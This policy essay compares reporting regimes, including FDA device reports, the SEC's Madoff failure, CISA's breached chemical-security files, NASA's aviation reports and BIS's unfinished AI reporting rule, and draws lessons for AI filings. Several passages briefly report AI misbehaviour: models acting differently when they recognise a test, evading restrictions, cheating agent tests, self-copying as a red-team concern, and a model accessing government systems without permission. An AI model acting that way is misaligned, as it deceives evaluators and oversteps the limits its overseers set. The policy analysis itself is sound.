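Makers of medical devices must report injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes individual reports in a database called MAUDE. Doctors and researchers search it for devices that are hurting people. From 2000, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic tallies instead of individual reports, such as quarterly or yearly ones, according to the law-firm article *Obscure FDA device reporting exemptions draw patient and provider concern*. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting and kept the tallies in an internal database.

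Tallying reports of a known fault is easy to defend because each new report adds little, but a tally drops the details that help a reader work out the cause. An individual report might name a model of surgical stapler and describe how it cut a blood vessel and failed to seal it, whereas a tally might show only that the maker received 300 reports of malfunction that quarter. Anybody who searched only the public database would see neither the report nor the tally.

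Kaiser Health News found that at least 1.1 million incidents, covering about 100 devices, had gone into the internal database since 2016. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, the public database, but serious injuries did not. Kaiser Health News also reported that for surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE listed fewer than 100 injuries, while the internal database held nearly 10,000 reports.

The FDA's count, which covers a longer period, suggests a smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2018 the agency received more than 110,000 reports of stapler malfunctions or injuries, and more than 56,000 of them were not public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*. That leaves roughly 54,000 public reports, or almost 7,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 100 in 2016. The two counts probably include different kinds of event. The eight-year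 count is safer to use, and it means doctors could see only about half of the reports.

The FDA had all the reports throughout, but it lacked outside readers. Doctors who use a device every week will notice things in a report that an official may miss, and they can stop using the device without waiting for the regulator. After the investigation, the FDA began analysing the stapler reports and announced that it would end the programme. In the summer of 2019 it put the whole database online, including 5.7 million incidents that the public had never seen (Lupkin, 2019).

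### How the SEC misread the warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, had warnings about him for 16 years. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate how the agency handled them. His office searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and hired outside experts to repeat parts of the SEC's work.

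Between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him. "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", the 2005 version of one complaint, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations in response to the complaints, but staff never checked with an independent party whether Madoff had made the trades he reported. Experts hired by Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, considered that check the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme.

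Staff came close several times:

- In 1992 they wanted trading records kept by the Depository Trust Company, an independent body, and got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, they wrote a letter asking another body for independent trading data and never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In the other examination, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use answered that it had no record of transactions in his account for the period in question. An assistant director decided that this needed no follow-up, and the examiners under him testified that they never saw the answer.
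- During the investigation that followed the 2005 complaint, they asked whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The answer was that he held none, and they took it no further.

The last two answers were close to proof. Madoff's supposed strategy depended on options, so a reader who understood it would have seen at once what it meant that he had none. SEC staff caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain them, and accepted his explanations. The two examinations also ran at the same time in different offices, and one team learned about the other from Madoff.

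Kotz found that the examination teams were relatively inexperienced and had looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). The opening statement of the Senate Banking Committee (2009) attributed this to supervisors telling staff to look only for frauds they understood. International Business Times' *SEC contrite for failure to uncover Madoff* reported that three staff members who discounted the 2005 complaint had never investigated a Ponzi scheme. They also distrusted the complaint's author because he competed with Madoff.

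Private firms that could not compel Madoff to tell them anything saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest, so a lack of legal power does not explain the SEC's failure. Corruption does not seem to explain it either, since the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no improper connection with Madoff that had influenced the work. The unsent letter suggests that lack of time played some part. However, Kotz judged the staff already knowing that Madoff had run a fraud, and one failure can't show how often the SEC misread other complaints.

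His recommendations describe how an agency should handle the reports it receives. People who know the subject should review a complaint before anyone drops it. The agency should log why it did or did not act and who decided. When somebody alleges fraud, staff should check a sample of the data with an independent source.

### The chemical plants' security files

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to run a programme to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Plants used an online tool to send the agency their chemical holdings, an assessment of their vulnerabilities and a security plan. The plans could describe fences, alarms and cybersecurity controls, and the assessments could identify gaps such as a lack of training. These documents would be very useful to anyone planning to attack a plant or steal from it.

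An intruder had access to the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder got in through a network device made by Ivanti and installed a web shell on it, which is a program for running commands remotely. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. Its investigation found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or taken any data.

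Encryption probably explains much of that result. The filings were encrypted, and CISA had kept the keys where the intruder's kind of access could not reach them. Even so, CISA could not rule out that someone had seen the filings. The breach put enough people and organisations at risk to count as a major incident under federal law, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

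CISA was slow to notify the plants. Its letter to them (CISA, 2024) is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion, though TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024) noted that officials had been confirming the breach to reporters since March. Plants would have needed to know in January to change their locks or move their cameras promptly.

CISA also kept a lot of old material. The letter covers filings from June 2007 to July 2023. A security plan from 2008 is of little use to a regulator that has a newer one, but parts of it may still be accurate enough to help an attacker. A deletion date would have made the breach less serious. But collecting little can also cause problems. Plants had sent CISA the names of employees and visitors to check for terrorist ties, but CISA had no authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask the plants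 to warn these people, and the plants could refuse.

Banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs) have leaked too. In 2020 a consortium of more than 100 news organisations published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on what American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* called a FinCEN data leak. According to BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were at the Heart of the FinCEN Files*, the journalists used the leaked SARs to expose flaws in the authorities' use of such reports.

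### Why pilots' reports get read

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. A safety analyst screens each report. When one suggests a hazard, staff alert an organisation that can address it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, and they have sent more than 8,150 of these alerts.

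NASA runs the reporting programme because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised that pilots would not trust one it ran itself, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The FAA makes the rules and punishes pilots who break them, whereas NASA cannot fine anyone. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter before sharing a report. Pilots also have an incentive to file, because a prompt report can protect them from a penalty. A NASA briefing (2016) lists a written report to NASA among the conditions for this protection.

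A presentation by NASA (2021) describes the people who read the reports as highly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, with more than 600 years in aviation between them. A retired controller who reads that two aircraft received the same altitude knows what should have happened and can judge how unusual the mistake was.

In an older article, the system's director told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. Only 20% went on to full processing, in which staff contact the person who filed, write a summary and put the report in the public database. This arrangement makes sense for a small office because an expert can spend a few minutes on each report to find those that describe dangers, leaving more time to study them carefully. The director still wanted more money, as the system's budget had been flat since 1997.

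As reports have increased, the system has sent fewer alerts per report. By June 2016 it had received 1.37 million reports and sent about 6,200 alerts, one for every 220 reports. Since then it has received roughly 930,000 more reports and sent about 1,950 alerts, one for every 480. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) projected 243 alerts from just over 100,000 reports that year, which is close to the more recent rate. Analysts may have less time for each report, or pilots may now file more reports about trivial matters.

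NASA officials called the number of alerts a benchmark of success. It is a better measure than the number of reports received, but it still counts only the letters sent. If an analyst warns an airport about a confusing runway sign, flight crews are safer only once the airport changes the sign, which NASA cannot require.

### Can an unread filing still be worth having?

Defenders of reporting duties can reasonably reply that a filing is useful even if nobody opens it for years. Preparing it forces the firm to do an analysis it might otherwise have skipped. A firm that puts a false statement in writing also takes a risk. And if something goes wrong, investigators have a dated record of what the firm knew.

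Only 11.7% of IRS-CI's new investigations began with a financial filing, but in 88.6% of them banks or others had filed at least one report on the main suspect. Investigators who were already interested in someone could therefore usually find a report on them. The 88.6% figure somewhat overstates how useful the reports are, because filers send 21.5 million cash reports a year and many people who handle a lot of money will appear in one whether or not it helps the case. FinCEN also cites a 98% conviction rate for cases with filings, but this is weak evidence that filings help without the rate for cases that had none.

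Agencies do use some old reports. They opened 5.7% of cash reports through FinCEN's portal within three years of filing and 7.6% within nine years, though GAO could calculate the nine-year figure only for reports from 2014. So perhaps a quarter of the reports opened within nine years are first opened after the third year. Police also value having the reports available. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought that a higher reporting threshold, which would mean fewer reports, would hurt their ability to fight crime.

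The low cost of filing a cash report also matters. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to put the average cost to the filer at about $3.40. If agencies open 5.4% of reports, filers spend about $63 per opened report, which many investigators would consider good value. Some banks gave much higher estimates, up to $81 per report. At $81, each opened report would cost filers $1,500.

Making a firm analyze its own vulnerabilities has a real benefit, but it is harder to measure. A chemical plant that had to list its vulnerabilities may have fixed some of them before CISA read the list. But the plant could have done the same analysis and kept it in a safe on site for an inspector to read. Copying it to a central database did not improve the plant's analysis, and it put the weaknesses of thousands of sites in one place for an intruder to find. A firm that expects no one to read its analysis also has little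 reason to do it well.

Deterrence depends on the chance that somebody will eventually check. A firm that cares only about money will tell the truth if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone discovers the lie, F is the full cost of discovery to the firm and G is what the firm gains by lying. If discovery would cost $1 million and the chance of it is 1%, the lie pays whenever it is worth more than $10,000. An unread filing still deters lies if a later accident would send investigators back to it, because that keeps p well above zero.

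Customers react to filing duties even when few people open the filings. FinCEN reported more than 500,000 SARs in 2023 about structuring, the practice of breaking up cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. If the banks' suspicions were right, many people changed their behaviour to avoid a report that law enforcement would probably never have opened, though the duty didn't stop the underlying conduct.

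Deterrence failed with Madoff. He lied to examiners and they accepted his answers, which taught him that he was unlikely to be caught. He also told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business. Kotz concluded that the failed examinations gave Madoff credibility and encouraged more people to invest. A careless review can therefore do more harm than no review, because outsiders take it as evidence that the firm is sound.

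The defence is strongest for filings that are cheap, easy to search and useful mainly as proof of past events, and weakest for warnings about a continuing danger. The FDA did study its hidden stapler reports in 2019, but those from 2011 would have helped patients more if used that year.

### What carries over to AI filings

Volume is the most obvious difference. If 15 AI developers each filed once a quarter, an agency would receive 60 filings a year, about as many as the suspicious activity reports that FinCEN receives every seven minutes. The agency could read all of them and, except during a surge, could not blame volume if it didn't.

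AI filings would also take a long time to write, roughly 333 hours a year per company under the federal proposal. Opening only one report in 19 may be acceptable when each costs $3.40 and a bank's software fills in most of it, but it would be far too few when the filings take two months of an engineer's time.

FinCEN's approach of storing everything and searching it later would work badly for AI filings. A bank report names a person, and an investigator can search for that name. The important sentence in an AI filing may be a remark on page 40 that a model gave different answers when it seemed to recognise a test. Nobody would think to search for that remark before reading it. The filings would still be useful as evidence after an accident, particularly if they showed that the developer had known about the fault.

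An agency also can't rely on patterns across thousands of reports, as researchers who study medical devices can. With 60 filings, each reader has to judge whether a single long document makes sense, which is much closer to what SEC staff faced with Madoff. The advice to check a sample with an independent source still applies, but it is harder to follow because no outside body keeps records of a developer's private safety tests, as the Depository Trust Company did for share ownership. If a developer rents its computers, their owner can confirm roughly how much computation a training run used. But to check a claim about what the model can do, the agency would need access to the model so that it could repeat the test.

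The stapler case applies to any summary filing, including the one that large developers send to California. If a company reports that its monitoring caught "a small number" of attempts by a model to get around restrictions, the reader needs to know how many there were, what the model tried and who noticed. An agency can ask for a short entry on each event, with a total at the top. There are so few filers that the extra reading is manageable.

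An agency could copy NASA's practice of having experts do a quick first reading of each report and phone the person who filed it. It could also separate the office that receives reports from the one that imposes fines, but the receiving office would have to pass on serious cases for anyone to act on them. Anonymity is harder with so few companies. Protection from penalties also looks less attractive when the filer is a large company that could use it to shield a deliberate decision. A NASA-style channel would suit the developers' employees better, because there are thousands of them and each has reason to fear speaking up.

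Secure storage matters at least as much for AI as it did for the chemical plants, but it is easier with few filers. FinCEN needs an online system because it has 335,000 filers. An agency with 15 could move each document to a computer with no network connection on the day it arrives, and delete it once a newer version replaces it, unless investigators still need the old one.

Madoff's use of SEC examinations to reassure investors should worry any agency that receives AI filings. A developer can truthfully tell customers that it reports its risk assessments to the government, and many will assume that an official has checked them. If the agency has only stored the assessments, it should say so publicly.

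## The US Bureau of Industry and Security and the federal reporting rule that was never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is best known for export controls. It decides whether American companies may sell sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, to buyers abroad. It also surveys industries that the armed forces depend on, typically asking companies about their staff, suppliers, finances and research. It usually does this because the Defense Department, NASA or another agency wants to know whether American industry is losing an ability the agency needs.

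BIS came to collect AI filings through these surveys. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report regularly on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President gather information on whether industry can support national defence. An earlier order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to BIS.

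BIS could therefore start quickly. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said in its announcement of the rule that AI reporting would build on its "long history" of industry surveys. That experience was probably of limited help, because a survey of shipyards mostly collects facts that a company already has in its accounts, while a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon needs a specialist to interpret it.

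### How the proposed rule would have worked

The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 set out a quarterly cycle:

1. The company checks its activities against the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster counts only if its machines also exchange data at more than 300 gigabits per second. The threshold speed is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach at the 16-bit precision common in training.
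2. It emails its six-month notice by the 15th of January, April, July or October.
3. BIS sends questions, along with instructions on how to answer them.
4. The company answers. BIS can send incomplete answers back until they are complete, and the company can ask for more time to answer clarifying questions.
5. A company with nothing new to report must confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it can stop filing.

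BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, with a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

The questions had to cover the security of training, model weights, red-teaming, and anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS said in the Federal Register that it wanted red-team results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

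Companies would have had 30 days to answer questions, 14 to make corrections and seven to provide clarifications, which together would have used up much of each quarter. If BIS sent its questions on 15 April, the day a notice was due, the answers would arrive by 15 May. Even if BIS staff did their part instantly, one round of corrections and one of clarifications could take until 5 June. That would leave BIS 40 days before the next notices to write questions, check whether answers were complete and work out what they meant.

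BIS could also have learned of a fast training run only after it had finished. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run would not have had to report it until 15 July. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its peak, performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

The proposal lists the decisions the government hoped to make, but has almost nothing on how BIS would analyse the answers. It doesn't specify who would read them, by when, or how they would judge a test. Staff would have had to send back an incomplete answer, but would have had no duty to challenge a complete one that described a weak test. The rule also had no separate channel for reporting incidents. If someone had stolen a model's weights in May, the company would not have had to mention the theft in its July notice, and BIS would have had to find out through its questions.

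### The survey that companies did answer

BIS had already asked companies similar questions in its mandatory survey of January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported on the new requirement three days after BIS sent the survey. BIS wrote in the proposed rule that it had collected information through the survey, so at least some companies answered. It also promised that companies that had already given complete answers would only need to report changes.

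BIS later called the survey a pilot. It did not say in the proposed rule or its announcement how many companies had answered, who had read the answers or whether anyone had acted on them. The only visible result is the proposed rule. More than seven months after sending the survey, when it already held some of this kind of information, BIS was still asking the public how to collect and store it.

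It is unclear what happened to the answers after January 2025, though they may still be in BIS's files. The Defense Production Act makes them confidential, so the end of Biden's order did not make them public.

### Plenty of power to ask, little to act

The proposed rule used only written questions, but the Defense Production Act gives the government broader powers. Section 705 lets it require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect a company's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. BIS could perhaps have argued that a model counts as property it may inspect, which would have let officials repeat a developer's tests, but it did not claim this power.

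BIS had much less power to act on what it learned. If a developer had reported that its model gave testers substantial help with a biological weapon and that its security was poor, BIS could have asked more questions, advised the armed forces not to use the model, or recommended spending on defences. The rule gave it no power to delay the training run, order better security or block the launch.

Export controls gave BIS one other way to act. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited chip exports. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule also restricted exports of the weights of models above a computing threshold. BIS might have used a worrying filing to decide which weights needed tighter control, but export controls would not have applied to a dangerous model on sale inside the United States. BIS abandoned the rule a few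 months later.

Confidentiality was the strongest part of the system on paper. The Act forbids the government to disclose survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. A developer could therefore describe its weaknesses with little fear that a competitor would get the document through a public-records request.

The proposal includes no sensitivity levels, access logs or rules for sharing, though BIS may have had internal procedures from its other surveys. It also doesn't specify whether scientists at another agency could read a full answer. Since BIS often runs surveys at other agencies' request, it presumably had some way to share results within the government. Consulting a biologist outside the government would have been harder, because showing her a test result might have counted as disclosure.

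### Who would have read the answers

The proposed rule lists one contact, an official in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, and one email address for notices. It gives no budget or headcount for the AI work and mentions no AI specialists. BIS planned to collect the information under an approval it already had for industry surveys.

The earlier workload formula gives a rough estimate of how many analysts the Bureau needed. Every notice of a large training run or cluster would have led to questions, so q, the share of filings needing follow-up, is 1. If 15 companies each filed four full notices a year, and each notice took 20 hours to read and 150 hours to follow up, the work would take 60 × (20 + 150), or 10,200 hours, which is almost seven full-time analysts. If each company instead filed one full notice a year and three short updates that took two hours each, two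 analysts would be enough.

Two people would still struggle with the range of subjects. The answers would have covered data-centre security, cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of models that might copy themselves, and few people can judge a developer's work in all four.

BIS has had plenty of other work since. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the Commerce Department had withdrawn a planned rule on chip exports while officials debated its replacement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that show the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. In November alone, the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and added seven companies to its export blacklist. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia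 customer that Commerce agents had spent months investigating for suspected smuggling. Members of both parties are demanding tighter chip controls, so any official BIS moved to AI filings would leave work that Congress is watching closely.

### Objections to the rule

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. The rule's legal basis was the easiest part to challenge, and *Coordinated Disclosure* doubted it. BIS could reply that the Act expressly covers reports and studies of industry's ability to support national defence. BIS also tied each subject in the rule to national defence, arguing, for example, that the armed forces cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.

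The argument works well for questions about security and reliability. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could influence events, because those tests have little to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces. BIS argued that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use such models. A court might have accepted some of the questions and rejected others.

A second objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. By BIS's account, all or virtually all models in use in 2024 fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule would have missed any dangerous model that already existed. BIS expected to update the threshold as technology advanced, and starting high would at least have kept the number of filings manageable.

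The cost to companies is a weaker objection. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. That is very little for companies that can afford the computers the rule covered. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, cost alone would be a poor reason to drop the rule.

### What the end of the order left behind

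The comment period had been closed for 101 days when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had cited the order as part of its legal authority for the proposed rule, and after the revocation it had no instruction to finish the rule. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May, it issued a statement rejecting the previous administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies", which made a revival of the reporting rule unlikely.

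Revoking the order left in place the Defense Production Act and the older order that delegated the Act's survey power. A president could therefore tell BIS to propose a similar rule without a new AI law. The survey power expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would first have to check that it was still in force.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department had people who could judge a developer's tests, but they worked outside BIS. They were at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Leading developers had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. BIS could have asked the institute to help read red-team results, but the proposed rule does not mention it.

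In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no duties on companies. The center's job is still to test and assess models.

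The Center has relevant skills, but the priorities that NIST (2026) gave it in March do not include receiving or reviewing developers' filings. NIST lists the Center's research on how models cheat in tests of AI agents, which anyone reading a developer's test results needs to understand, and its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. The five priorities are spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use and protecting American AI from adversaries.

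The Center is also small. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and says that is too little for the Center's responsibilities. A budget of $10 million would pay for about 19 people at the cost per employee that *Coordinated Disclosure* allowed for its clearinghouse, and the Center also has to pay for testing models.

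Officials and legislators have supported giving the Center more resources. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that it could benefit from them (FedScoop, 2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the Center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. A NIST budget presentation (2026) proposes increasing its funding from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The Center was also trying to recruit AI experts in March, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

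The Center has other problems that money would not solve. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that someone had ordered the Center to stop publishing its evaluations. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the Center had stopped publishing them. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had asked the Center's staff to report to it informally.

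Critics worry that the White House could suppress or alter findings that AI companies dislike, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring the Center influence and funding. Both could happen. More influence would help the Center get answers from developers, but outsiders cannot check its judgement if it publishes nothing. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends that Congress increase the Center's funding and protect its work from political turnover.

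### Does any federal body receive mandatory filings now?

As of December 2026, no federal law or final rule requires frontier developers to file regular reports, though investigators can demand documents in particular cases. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a framework for giving the government early access to models. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the framework is voluntary and creates no mandatory licensing. Semafor reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under procedures it does not plan to publish. Unlike BIS's questionnaire, this arrangement lets officials test a model themselves, but only if the developer agrees.

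The closest thing to a mandatory filing is a demand from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump appointed to lead AI policy. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had used government and other systems without permission, the group told AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The group described reporting as a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

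A press statement cannot create a legal duty without a statute or rule behind it. The group discussed no new statutes or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the group's vice chairs, was assigned to build a reporting system for developers. On 12 November he was still describing progress on national standards for those reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

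Separately, six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones they agreed to on 3 December, including hiring an outside auditor by the end of the month and having an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government.

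Congress could make reporting mandatory. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered one such bill in June, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Tam's *United States*, a legal guide from November, confirms that no federal proposal for mandatory reporting had become law. The Super Intelligence Force has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

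## The Cyberspace Administration of China and review before launch

China requires registration before launch, so staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have to deal with every application. The CAC also enforces China's internet censorship, and its tests of AI models focus on the content of a model's output.

### Two registries that are easy to confuse

The CAC opened its algorithm registry in 2022 for services that recommend or rank content, such as news feeds. In 2023 it extended the registration requirement to cover synthetic images, video and voices. A company fills in an online form, describes the algorithm and attaches a self-assessment. Under the 2022 rules, it has ten working days after launch to do this. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes this registration as largely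 a formality.

The generative AI registration is much harder to get than the algorithm registration. It is based on Article 17 of the interim measures of August 2023, which only requires a security assessment and a filing with the algorithm registry. Officials added the generative AI registration as a separate procedure, and public chatbots usually go through both. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the algorithm registration as a procedural check through an online system. For the generative AI registration, officials consult the company repeatedly and test its model.

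If an app only calls a registered model, a local office registers it and the company does not have to submit a security assessment.

China registers algorithms and generative AI services separately, so a count of registrations means little unless the system is specified. The algorithm registry held 5,822 entries in November 2025, while 748 services had completed the generative AI registration by the end of that year. A company's entries in the algorithm registry are also a poor guide to how advanced its models are. Pi and colleagues found 33 entries for Tencent and only two for DeepSeek.

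### One application, from the form to the number

A guide from the local government in Guangzhou, Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the route for a company there:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and gets a registration form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes up the results.
3. It sends the provincial office the form, the security assessment, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also describes how the algorithm works and what data it used.
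4. It gives the office test accounts, some with its moderation filters switched on and some with them off.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it doesn't pass, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
6. The national office reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical evaluation. A model that passes gets a number, and one that fails has to start the registration again.

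By this description, officials test the model themselves twice. The unfiltered accounts are a good idea because a filter that deletes bad answers can hide a model that produces many of them. A tester with both filtered and unfiltered accounts can distinguish a model that rarely produces bad answers from one whose bad answers are being deleted.

Practice has not always matched the guide. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward the documents to Beijing. Both accounts may be true, but of different provinces.

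### What the model has to pass

The company's self-assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

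| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, judged by people; another 1,000 judged by software | 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | The model refuses no more than 5% |
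| Training data of each kind, such as text or images | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and must update the library every week and its test questions every month.

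Before collecting training data from a source, the company has to sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". An early, much stricter draft of the rules required every source to reflect core socialist values, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

The pass marks apply to the whole question set, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. In a bank of 2,000 questions, each political or discrimination risk needs only 50 questions, or 2.5%. A model that got all 50 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness, since one risk may account for only 20 of its 500 questions. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would score 96%.

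Officials may ask for more than the standard requires. In 2024 the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). Pi and colleagues call the new standard the de facto benchmark for registration. But CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

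### The power to delay, refuse and remove

Scholars have disagreed about whether the registration is in effect a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office, with Matt Sheehan, who found that officials withheld registration until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for chatbots open to the public.

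Outright refusal seems rare because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again, so the main sanction is delay. According to NBC Chicago, a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round for reasons it never understood and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting". The review did make the company change its product, while BIS cannot show that its survey had a similar effect. But if nobody told the company what was wrong, it may have learned how to pass without fixing what worried the testers.

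The CAC can also act after launch. Pi and colleagues list forced removal, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible as possible penalties. App stores help enforce the rules, and some now require a registration number before listing an app. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) record in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that one large store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect.

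In 2026 officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Fewer than 1,600 services and apps had registered under the generative AI rules by the end of June, so most of the products in the campaign cannot have been registered. Some may not have needed to register, but plenty of AI appears to reach the Chinese public without this review.

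The rules require a security assessment and a registration, but Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the repeated consultations and tests that officials add. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law-making might follow. China still has no general AI law, though one has been in the State Council's plans since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In July the national planning agency promised to speed up the drafting.

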